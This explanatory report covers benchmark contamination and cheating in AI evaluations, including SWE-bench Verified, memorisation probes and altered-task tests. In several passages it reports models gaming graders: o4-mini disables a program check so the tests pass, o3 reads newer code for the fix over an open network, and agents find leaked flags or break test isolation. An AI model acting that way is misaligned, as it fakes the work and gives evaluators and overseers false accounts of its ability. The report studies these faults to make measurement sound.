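# Contamination and exploitable flaws in AI evaluation environments, and who is responsible for them

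## What an evaluation environment is and how its scores go wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing AI models. Software usually runs the tasks and grades the results, and the score is most often the percentage of tasks a model passes. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, buyers consult them, and researchers use them to judge how fast the field is advancing. The evaluation environment consists of the instructions, files, tools and any network connection the model has during the test, along with the software that runs the task and grades the result. A score can mislead because the model saw the answers in training, found them during the test, or satisfied the grader without doing the work, or because the task itself is faulty.

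Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that work in steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) say in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that agents are harder to test because the designer has to build a whole working environment, and because agents produce free text, code or edited files, which no simple answer key can mark. The AI developer Anthropic, on its engineering blog, calls one attempt at a task a "trial" and the complete record of that attempt, including every tool call and intermediate result, a "transcript". Evaluators often run several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run.

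### From a bug report to a percentage

SWE-bench, a test of programming, shows how the parts fit together. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took its tasks from GitHub, where programmers share code repositories. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. Somebody then proposes a code change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They ran those tests before and after each fix and discarded every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

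For each task, the model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the repository as it stood before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines of code. It does not see the tests or the human fix, which researchers call the gold patch and use as the reference answer. The model edits the code, and the grader applies the edit to a snapshot of the old repository inside a container (an isolated software environment that behaves the same way on every machine), adds the developers' tests and runs them. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already passed and check that the edit broke nothing else. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), an attempt fails if any test of either kind fails, so a partial fix scores the same as no fix. The overall score is the percentage of tasks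 resolved. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, scored 1.96%.

Most SWE-bench scores now in circulation come from a smaller version called SWE-bench Verified. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500 that looked sound. The top score on this version had reached 80.9% by the time OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

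Four other benchmarks come up repeatedly in research on faulty scores:

- Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks for an agent at a command line, each with an instruction, a container, a test suite and a worked solution, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes it. In version 2.1 the tests run inside the same container that the agent has been working in, according to *Occamy-1.0* (2026).
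- BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions, by the count in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), whose short answers are hard to find on the live web and easy to check.
- Cybench takes its tasks from professional-level hacking competitions, *Cybench* (2024) explains. The agent must break into a system or examine software to recover a secret string, the "flag".
- WebArena, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, sets 812 tasks on working imitations of a shop, a forum and other sites. For many of them the grader inspects the site afterwards to see whether, say, the order exists.

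Several parties are involved in any published score. The benchmark designer writes the tasks and the grader, the model developer trains the model, and the evaluator runs the test and publishes the score. A leaderboard operator may then collect scores from many evaluators into a public ranking. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, OpenAI curated SWE-bench Verified, trains models, and published its own models' scores on the benchmark for a year and a half. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mainly evaluates models that others have trained. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) also counts deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, among those who run evaluations.

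### Four ways a score misleads

Training contamination means that a model's training data included test items or close copies of them. SWE-bench is an obvious candidate because its repositories are public and many developers train on them. OpenAI compares the effect to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for a related effect by comparing tasks from before 2023 with later ones. Claude 2, given the files to edit, resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. The researchers judged that models were unlikely to "cheat" by recalling a later version of the code, but with scores this low, an effect would have been hard to detect. By February 2026, OpenAI could get every frontier model it probed to reproduce the fix or the exact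 wording of some tasks.

In solution contamination, the model obtains the answer during the test. CAISI defines it as solving a task with information beyond what the designer intended and beyond what the real situation would offer. SWE-bench tasks are old bugs, so every later version of the software contains the fix. When CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified, it left the network open so that agents could install the packages they needed, and OpenAI's model o3 used the connection to read newer versions of the code it was meant to fix. The answer can also be inside the test environment. In CAISI's Cybench runs, agents found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. A benchmark published after the model was trained is just as vulnerable, because the model does not need to remember the answer from training.

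Grader gaming means passing the grader's check without doing what the evaluator wants, for example by making the tests pass without fixing the bug. In one CAISI transcript, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that triggered one of the program's internal checks when certain entries overlapped. The suggested fix in the issue was to remove the duplicates, but the model disabled the check instead, and the tests passed. Many papers call this reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts.

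The last kind of fault is a broken task, for which the designer is responsible. Its instructions or tests are so faulty that correct work fails or incomplete work passes. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench Verified task whose hidden tests import a function by a name the issue never mentions. A programmer who solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails with an import error. In τ-bench, where an agent handles customers' requests, incomplete work can pass. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o.

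According to Zhu and colleagues, a sound test meets two conditions. A model should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested (task validity), and the grader should report a pass if and only if the model has completed the task (outcome validity). Contamination of either kind undermines task validity, because a model can then produce a working fix without the skill of finding one, while grader gaming undermines outcome validity. A broken task can undermine either, and a task may have several faults at once.

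### What counts as cheating

CAISI counts both solution contamination and grader gaming as evaluation cheating. In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the designer implemented it, and so solves the task "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". This definition does not depend on what the model understood or whether it broke a stated rule.

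CAISI leaves the model's intent out because the purpose of the test is measurement. People use a score to predict how a model will do on work outside the test. A model that passed by copying a later fix will have nothing to copy when the bug is new, so the prediction fails whether the model knew that copying was out of bounds or took the newer code for a legitimate resource. Loopholes also distort comparisons by penalising models that keep closer to the spirit of the instructions. CAISI considers a model's willingness to flout that spirit important for users, but treats it as a separate question.

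Applying the definition requires knowing what the evaluator intended. Searching the web is cheating on Cybench, but BrowseComp is designed to test it. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI allowed internet access for one purpose, and o3 used it for another. Any count of cheating depends partly on unwritten expectations, so CAISI advises evaluators to put clear rules in the instructions and to agree, for each benchmark, on what an agent may use.

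### How errors change a ranking

A short formula shows what these faults do to a score. Let *a* be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, by the ability the test is for. Let *b* be the share of that correct work which the grader rejects, and *h* the share of the remaining tasks which the model passes anyway, by whatever route. Then

observed score = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*h*.

The first term is correct work that the grader accepts, and the second is unearned passes. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) calls the two errors over-rejection, which lowers scores, and over-acceptance, which raises them.

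Suppose the grader rejects a tenth of all correct work, so *b* = 0.1. One model solves half the tasks and passes 30% of the rest without solving them. Its score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. A better model solves 60% of the tasks and never passes one it has not solved. Its score is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, six points below the weaker model's.

The ranking is wrong because *h* differs between the two models. If the better model had also passed 30% of the tasks it didn't solve, it would have scored 66% and the order would have been right, although the measured gap would have been six points instead of the true ten. In general, errors that affect all models equally multiply every gap by (1 − *b* − *h*). This narrows the gaps but preserves the ranking, as long as *b* + *h* is below one.

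*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to tests graded by a language model. It takes its correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. With the same error rates, 0.1 and 0.3, it shows that the expected score is too high for every model whose true ability is below 75% and too low for every model above it. Evaluators can also estimate the error rates on a sample that humans have graded, then solve the formula for true ability: *a* = (score − *h*)/(1 − *b* − *h*).

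But each model's score has to be corrected with that model's own rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one shared set of rates can make a corrected comparison favor the wrong model. In the example above, correcting both scores with the weaker model's rates gives estimates of 50% and 40%, which widens the false lead from six points to ten. No shared correction of this form could have reversed that lead, because it applies the same increasing linear function to every score.

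Error rates differ between models. When CAISI searched models' Cybench runs, it found that only o3 and GPT-5 had solved tasks by finding flags or walkthroughs online. Over-rejection can vary too. OpenAI describes a task whose tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from its training that a later release of the software had introduced such a parameter, and solved the task. A model without that information could write a sensible fix and still fail, so training contamination can raise a score by lowering *b* as well as by raising *h*.

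The example uses 30% for clarity, not as a typical figure. CAISI's lower bounds on the share of runs that succeeded through one kind of cheating or the other range from 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified to 4.8% on an internal set of hacking tasks. But much less than 30% can change the ranking of closely matched models. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that incomplete tests alone had made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions on SWE-bench Verified incorrect.

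### Which remedy fails against which leak

Earlier classifications of contamination mostly served people building detectors. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks for someone who is about to publish a score, has taken certain precautions and wants to know which threats remain, so it groups leaks by the remedy that fails to stop them.

One of their five types covers information that reached the model during the run. The other four cover information that reached it in training, and they differ in what that information was about: the test item itself, the material behind the item, the event that later settled the answer, or the general pattern of such items.

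| Type | What reaches the model | What closes it | Remedy it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, in any form | Keeping the item private; filtering it out of training data | (none) |
| Derivative | The source document behind the item | Control over sources; items that require combining several sources | Keeping the item private |
| Temporal | The outcome that settled the answer | Items still unresolved when the training data end | Control over sources, which predate the outcome |
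| Distributional | The pattern that many such items share | Altered or regenerated items that test the same ability | Writing new items after the training data end |
| Acquired | The answer, during the run | Cleaning and isolating the environment; reading transcripts | Every remedy applied to training data |

The first two rows differ in whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. A paraphrased or translated test question in the training data counts as direct contamination, because secrecy would have kept it out. A medical test built from published case reports is derivatively contaminated from the day its designers finish it, even if they keep it private. Temporal contamination occurs when a model is supposed to use only the evidence available before a discovery, but its training data include the discovery. For example, a question might ask which gene causes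 a disease when the model has already seen the answer. Distributional contamination covers models that do well on newly written word problems but do worse when someone changes the names and numbers. Angulo and colleagues concede that this last type is different in kind, because it changes what the score measures and overlaps with the older question of whether a test measures the right thing.

Acquired contamination extends CAISI's category of solution contamination by one level. The agent may find the answer in the environment or on the web, or it may break through the isolation around the test, as agents did in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Because this contamination occurs in a particular run of a particular model, no designer can rule it out in advance, so Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form to accompany each score. Their scheme excludes grader gaming. They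 class an action as contamination if it changes the information the model has about the answer, and as grader gaming if it changes what the grader does with an answer already fixed. This distinction affects the remedy. OpenAI classified web searches for benchmark solutions as reward hacking in its account of the July events, but Angulo and colleagues class them as acquired contamination, which calls for isolation rather than a better grader.

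Their central claim is that a held-out set, meaning test items that the designer keeps private, prevents only the direct type. This is persuasive for the derivative, temporal and distributional types, since none of them requires the model to have seen the item. It is somewhat too strong for the acquired type, because an agent with a web browser cannot find the answer online if the designer writes the task from scratch and nobody posts the answer. The claim holds better for private tasks built from public history, such as old bugs or past competitions, and for any task whose answer someone has left in the container.

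Even direct contamination is hard for outsiders to rule out, because only the developer of a closed model can inspect its training data. Angulo and colleagues argue that the truthful entry under direct contamination for such models is often "unknown".

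## Probing models for memorised test items

If a developer publishes its training data, anyone can search it for test items. Otherwise, outsiders have to infer whether the model was trained on them from what it writes or from the probabilities it assigns to text. In 2026 researchers found contamination by both routes, in cases ranging from a labelling accident to a model that wrote out nearly all of a coding benchmark.

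### Searching the training data

Developers usually search for contamination by listing every run of *n* consecutive words, called an n-gram, in each test item and flagging any training document that contains one of them. With *n* set to 13, a 60-word question yields 48 runs. The search requires only the data and takes little enough computation to run on trillions of words. Choosing *n* is difficult because short runs flag stock phrases such as "which of the following best explains", while long runs miss copies with a few changed words.

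The search misses rephrased items because it compares wording, not meaning. Changing every 13th word leaves no 13-word run intact, yet the question and its answer can stay the same. A translation changes nearly every word. Rephrasing usually also removes the canary string, a unique text that designers put in benchmark files so that developers can filter them out.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test questions. It matched the scores of GPT-4, a far larger model, and overlap searches failed to flag the training data. The researchers proposed a slower check, in which a language model compares each test item with the most similar training texts and judges whether they pose the same problem.

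That experiment was deliberate, but in July 2026 the same thing came to light in a model whose developers had not intended it. Soofi S is an open model from a German research consortium, with about 30 billion parameters and a training set of about 27 trillion tokens (word fragments). The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) summarises the consortium's account. To teach the model the format of common tests, the developers included rephrased practice questions labelled as training data in 25 benchmarks. One of these benchmarks was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On Hugging Face, which hosts it, GPQA has no training section, and its test questions carry the default label "train". The consortium's software selected questions by label, so rephrased GPQA test questions, including those of the widely used Diamond subset, went into the training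 data in English and machine-translated German.

Nobody noticed the problem during training, when the model's score on the affected GPQA tasks rose from 32.3 to 43.4, which looked no different from its progress on other tests. People outside the project found the questions after the release because the consortium had published its data. A full audit then found the same labelling problem in three more benchmarks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

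*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) excludes GPQA from the average scores it reports. According to The Decoder, the consortium recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison, and the ranking did not change. The consortium now checks its training data against every test question, whatever the label.

The accident did undermine one of the launch claims. The consortium had credited its German training data with a 9.6-point gain on GPQA Diamond over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Droste and colleagues had copied that model's architecture partly to isolate the effect of their data. But the data contained the test questions, and it is unclear how much of the gain they account for.

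### Inferring exposure from loss and completion

Without the training data, testers can look at the model's loss on the test items. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, given the text so far. Its loss on a passage of *T* tokens is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens).

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that text, and one that gives every token 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so the tester compares the loss on the test items with the loss on similar material the model cannot have seen, such as newly written questions of the same type. This requires token probabilities. Anyone can compute them for a model with public weights, but the provider of a closed model may not supply them.

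Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that a low loss on test items does not necessarily mean a model has memorised them. School arithmetic problems, for example, are formulaic, so a good model will predict them well whether or not it has seen them. The loss therefore has to be compared with the loss on other text, and the reliability of the result depends on how well that text is chosen.

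Completion tests don't require the model's probabilities, so they work through an ordinary chat window. The tester supplies the first half of a question, asks for the rest, and compares the reply with the original. The test is weaker than it could be because the first half can reveal much of the second. If a problem starts with a shop that sells apples at two prices, a model can guess much of what follows. Qin and colleagues point out that when part of the question is already in the prompt, a match can have explanations other than memorisation.

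Giving the model less information reduces the problem. *Priced Guidance* (2026) tests whether language models can generate future research ideas, so a paper that a model already knows is useless as a test item. The researchers gave the model a paper's title and asked for its research problem, method and findings. A judge model then scored the answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with the real paper. When they tried this with Claude Opus 5 on 849 papers dated between May 2023 and August 2026, recall was high for papers up to November 2025 and then fell sharply. The drop suggests that the model wasn't just guessing the contents from the titles, since recent papers should have been about as easy to guess as older ones. The researchers excluded every paper on which any of the models under test scored 80 or more, leaving 87 in the test set. Some of these may still be partly recalled, since a paper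 with a score of 79 stays in.

### Questioning models about SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI automated the questioning in February 2026. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, it gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, reference answer and tests, and instructed it to find out what GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could adapt its strategy as it went, varying the instructions, the question and the prefill (words placed at the start of the target model's reply for it to continue). After each turn, a judge model rated how much task-specific information had appeared, on a scale from "none" to "strong".

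An interrogator that holds the answer can give it away in its hints. OpenAI therefore had another judge check each strong case for this, and people reviewed the strong examples it published. They differ in how much the prompt supplied:

- GPT-5.2 received a task's identifier and part of a sentence from its description. It produced the exact condition that the human fix had added to Django, a web framework, in the right file and function.
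- Claude Opus 4.5 received an identifier and a description of the issue. It named the file and the function and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only an identifier. It reproduced details of the task description and the changed lines of the fix.

These examples show that all three models had seen the material, but not that they had seen the benchmark. The lines that GPT-5.2 recalled are in every later version of Django that kept the fix. The fix deleted the lines that Claude quoted, so they were in Django's public code before then. A model could have learned either set of lines from Django's code without seeing SWE-bench. This would be derivative contamination in Angulo and colleagues' classification. The distinction hardly matters for the score, because a model that remembers the fix has an advantage wherever it read it, but it matters a good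 deal for anyone who wants to accuse a developer of training on the test.

OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce. It warns that the three models probably differ in capability, which makes the probe a poor basis for ranking them by contamination. The same procedure found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, but the cases were much rarer and milder, and no model produced a complete reference answer word for word.

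### Letting a base model write on

A stronger test leaves the target out of the prompt entirely. It works on base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. A base model continues whatever text it receives. Evaluators usually show it a few solved questions followed by a new one, which it answers in the same format. The software normally stops it there. Qin and colleagues removed the stopping rules and let each model keep writing to a fixed length.

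Any base model will continue with more questions and answers in the same style, and a model that has learned only the style will make them up. Some of the models instead wrote out other questions from the same test set. For example, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved problem 66 of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, and then wrote out problems 67 to 70. It reproduced each one word for word with its reference program, including the misspelling "examble" in problem 67. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched the test set exactly and were in the same order. The matching order suggests that the training data included a copy of the benchmark file, not just scattered quotations from it.

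The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model produced the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together in one generated item. They ignored differences in capitalisation and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. A program with a renamed variable did not count, nor did a different program that passed the tests. They excluded the question being asked and the solved examples, and counted each leaked item once however often it appeared.

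Qin and colleagues applied this procedure to four base models on 20 benchmarks. The table shows the share of the test set they recovered for some of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| HumanEval+ (same problems, more tests) | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
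| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The high figures are very hard to explain unless the models were exposed to the test. The one exception the researchers identify is WinoGrande, a benchmark built from pairs of sentences that differ in a single word and have opposite answers. A model shown one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. All four models "leaked" between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, including the two with few matches elsewhere.

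The low figures are much weaker evidence. Qin and colleagues say that a zero does not establish clean training data, and their results for HumanEval+ show why. The benchmark reuses HumanEval's problems, and ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the problem statements. Yet ERNIE's strict leak rate was only 6.1%, apparently because it had learned HumanEval's reference programs and HumanEval+ has its own. A model trained on rephrased questions, as Soofi S was, could score zero for the same reason. The output limit ranged from 256 tokens per prompt on MMLU to 4,096 on GPQA, so the rates are not strictly comparable across benchmarks. The method also works poorly on finished assistants, which are trained to answer and stop.

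The rates also don't show how the test items got into the training data. HumanEval and GSM8K are public files, and Soofi S shows that a team can train on a test set because of a misleading label.

### The Anti-Hack score is a floor

To find out how much of a score rests on leaked items, Qin and colleagues recompute it with every leaked item marked wrong:

Anti-Hack score = correct answers to items that did not leak ÷ all items in the test.

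ERNIE solved all 164 HumanEval problems in the ordinary test, but it had recited 158 of them. Discounting those leaves six, or 3.66%. The same adjustment lowers its average over the 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first place to last. MiMo falls from 80.01 to 75.03, Hy3 from 79.86 to 78.55 and DeepSeek from 77.95 to 76.48. HumanEval, OpenBookQA and GSM8K account for about three quarters of ERNIE's loss.

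But 3.66% is almost no evidence of how well ERNIE can program. The Anti-Hack score treats every recited problem as one the model would have failed if it hadn't seen it. This is surely false for many of them, because HumanEval's problems are easy by current standards and Hy3 solves 89% of them with few leaks. A model that has recited 96% of a test cannot get an Anti-Hack score above 4%, however able it is. The score is therefore a lower bound, which assumes that recall supplied every leaked answer. This way of scoring partly causes the reversal of the ranking, so the reversal does not show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

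A fairer question is how well the model does on the items it did not recite. The published figures are enough to work this out, by dividing the Anti-Hack score by the share of items that did not leak:

accuracy on unrecited items = Anti-Hack score ÷ (1 − leak rate).

ERNIE correctly answered 97% (14.2 ÷ 0.146) of the OpenBookQA questions it did not recite, against 99% of those it did. The figures are about 86% and 92% on GSM8K, and 50% and 76% on GPQA-Main. The GPQA result is the most damaging because ERNIE's overall score of 59% is at least eight points ahead of the other three models, which score between 48% and 51%, but its score on the questions it did not recite is no better than theirs. Recall looks like the source of the lead, unless the recited questions are easier. Scoring the other models on the same 155 questions would show whether they are.

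These recalculated figures and the Anti-Hack score both assume that a model has not seen an item if it does not recite it. If the probe missed some leaked items, the model may have earned part of its remaining credit from memory, in which case even the floor is too high. On HumanEval+, for example, ERNIE keeps 78.66 of its 84.76 points under the strict rule, but only 1.22 if a match on the problem statement is enough to count as a leak. Applying that looser rule throughout lowers its average to 60.93.

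The adjustment errs in the opposite direction on WinoGrande. Qin and colleagues say that matches on this benchmark are not evidence of leakage, but they still deduct them. WinoGrande accounts for more than a third of the small losses of DeepSeek and Hy3, so both models appear even less contaminated than their Anti-Hack scores suggest.

### Hidden rules that a model recites as instructions

Agent benchmarks allow a different kind of probe because their hidden tests often check for details that the instructions leave out. If such a detail appears in a model's output before the model could have found it during the task, it must have come from training or a guess.

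Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) used this idea in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, a technical report from R40 Research. They studied Kimi K3.1, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. According to Qin and colleagues, in 23.3% of its attempts the model stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept applying the old rule.

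Comparing K3.1 Pro with its predecessor, Kimi K3, narrows down when the exposure happened. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, meaning that Moonshot trained the existing model further. A difference this large between the two suggests the exposure happened during that further training.

Qin and colleagues repeated the probe on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. They first let each model solve the tasks normally, while a judge model looked for hidden rules that were in neither the instructions nor any earlier tool output. K3.1 Pro produced at least one candidate on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), and K3 on 1 (1.6%). They then used a prefill to make each model list the instructions it had received, which raised the counts to 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) for K3.1 Pro and 6 (9.1%) for K3. The replication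 supports the original finding, but its 14.3% is not directly comparable with the original 23.3%, because the first is a share of tasks and the second a share of attempts.

One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale and specifies no vocal ranges. When asked for its instructions, K3.1 Pro listed ranges for all four voices that matched those checked by the hidden tests. The match may not come from memorisation, since textbooks give conventional ranges for choral voices and a model might fill them in unprompted. Convention is a less plausible explanation for what happened in a task on measuring radioactivity in food. K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction step that it had a physical reason to make, but decided against it on the ground that its instructions prohibited it. The instructions contained no such prohibition, but the hidden test accepts the answer K3.1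 Pro reached without the step.

Guesses like the vocal ranges probably explain some of the candidates, and K3's results give a rough idea of how many. A model told to list its instructions tends to add plausible ones, which may be why even K3 reached 9.1% with the prefill. The gap between the two models' rates is more informative than either rate alone. However, the counts are small, and an automatic judge made them.

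It is also unclear how K3.1 Pro learned the rules. Its training data may have included the text of the hidden tests, or it may have practised on the same or very similar tasks and learned the rules from whether its attempts passed. Qin and colleagues treat the hidden-rule results as signs of leakage and use the word "conclusive" only for the base models.

### Whether recall raised the score

A model that remembers a test item may still work out the answer without relying on that memory, or may get it wrong. To show that memory changed a result, a researcher needs a case in which the model would have been very unlikely to succeed without it.

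OpenAI first suspected contamination when its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, including the one with the unmentioned `edit_only` parameter. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, and the best published score had risen by only 6.0 points in the preceding six months. GPT-5.2 may not have relied on recall for all 31, since a model can sometimes guess an arbitrary name, and OpenAI shows the reasoning for only one of them. Even so, contamination could raise a score by as much as the progress that people were using the benchmark to measure.

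In other settings, recall seems to make no difference. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents as scientists in simulations of real laboratories, with tasks based on published studies. For each task, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name the source study, say what it remembered of it, and give the most likely answer without any experiments. The model scored 43.3 on the 9 tasks whose source it could name and 43.2 on the 22 whose source it did not recognise.

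Nine tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the studies a model recognises may be harder than the rest, which would hide any benefit from knowing them. *TwinLab-Bench* therefore includes a more direct check, in which the researchers changed the hidden truth behind some of the simulations so that the published conclusion no longer held. An agent repeating the literature would have given the old answer. In 8 of the 10 altered cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion matched the new facts. In the other two, Opus 5.5 did not pass the task.

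## Comparing scores on original tasks with scores on altered or new ones

Changing the facts behind a task, as in the altered simulations of *TwinLab-Bench*, is one way to test whether a score reflects the skill that a benchmark should measure. If it does, the score should hold when someone rewords the tasks, changes the numbers or writes new tasks of equal difficulty. A model that has learned the answers should do worse. Outsiders can run these tests on closed models and finished agents, because the tests require neither the training data nor token probabilities.

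The hard part is "equal difficulty". As a rough sum,

drop in score = effect of leaked items + effect of narrow practice + extra difficulty + chance.

Only the first term is evidence that the model saw the test. Most disputes over these experiments are about how much of a drop to attribute to each of the other terms.

### School arithmetic with new problems and new numbers

Early experiments used GSM8K, a set of school word problems from 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write about 1,200 new problems in the same style, without help from language models. They checked that the new set, GSM1k, resembled GSM8K in the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and the share of problems people could solve. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and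 several model families showed a drop at almost every size, but the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorization therefore probably explains part of the gap, but much of the variation between models must have other causes.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) altered existing problems instead. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and used a program to generate 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored higher on the original problems than they did on average across the new versions. A further experiment added an irrelevant clause to each problem, such as a remark that some of the kiwis in a fruit-counting problem were smaller than average, and scores fell by up to 65 points. This drop is weaker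 evidence of contamination than the first result, because an irrelevant clause also makes a problem harder.

The good result for strong models in 2024 is no guarantee for later ones, since ERNIE recited most of GSM8K's test questions in 2026.

### Code problems that resemble the training data

Researchers can also leave the tasks unchanged and sort them by how closely they resemble the training data. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) does this for HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP, using models whose training data are public. The models did much better on problems when the data contained very similar solutions. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) puts the gap in scores between the most and least similar problems at 32% to 62.5%.

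But these two groups of problems differ in difficulty as well as exposure. A program that reverses a string has thousands of near-copies online, and it is also easy to write. A model that had never seen the copies would still do better on the common problems than on the unusual ones.

Deliberate contamination avoids this difficulty, because the experimenter decides which items the model sees. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) describes such an experiment on code tasks, with uncontaminated control groups. Scores of large language models rose significantly when the training data contained a task together with its solution. Scores did not change when the data contained only the task, only the solution, or both but unlinked. Riddell and colleagues measured similarity by the solutions, which in ordinary code files often appear without the benchmark's problem statement. Some of the gap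 they found is therefore probably due to easy problems. The contamination experiment does not show how much, and it covered far fewer models than people now use.

### Using the date on which training data end

Evaluators can check for contamination without altering tasks or writing new ones by comparing a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff. The model cannot have trained on the later problems, so a sudden drop in its score at the cutoff suggests that it had seen some of the earlier ones.

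*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) applied this idea to OpenAI's GPT models, using problems from Codeforces and Project Euler, two programming and mathematics sites. Among older problems, the models did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub. This link disappeared for Codeforces problems published after the training data ended. If the link had existed only because popular problems were easier, it should have persisted.

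*LiveCodeBench* (2024) turned this method into a benchmark. It collects programming contest problems published since May 2023 and records when each appeared, so evaluators can test a model using only problems newer than its training data. In the first results, a DeepSeek model's score fell on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onward. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell on those published from November 2023, the month after its training data ended. If the DeepSeek model's score had fallen because the problems became harder in September, GPT-4o's score should have fallen then too.

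The reliability of a training cutoff date depends on the developer's account of the training data. Developers often train a model further after the main run, sometimes on newer material. Even a contest problem published after the cutoff can closely resemble an old one. Problems also stop being new to later models, and every problem in the first release of *LiveCodeBench* now predates the training cutoff of all current models.

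### MaxxBench

In October 2026 Gavin and Justin Lo applied the altered-task design to coding agents in MaxxBench. They started from DeepSWE, a benchmark by the company Datacurve. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 tasks across 91 active open-source projects in five languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so an agent cannot have learned the fix from a later version of the software, as it can on SWE-bench. Agents have no internet access during the test, and the grader checks how the finished program behaves without requiring a particular implementation.

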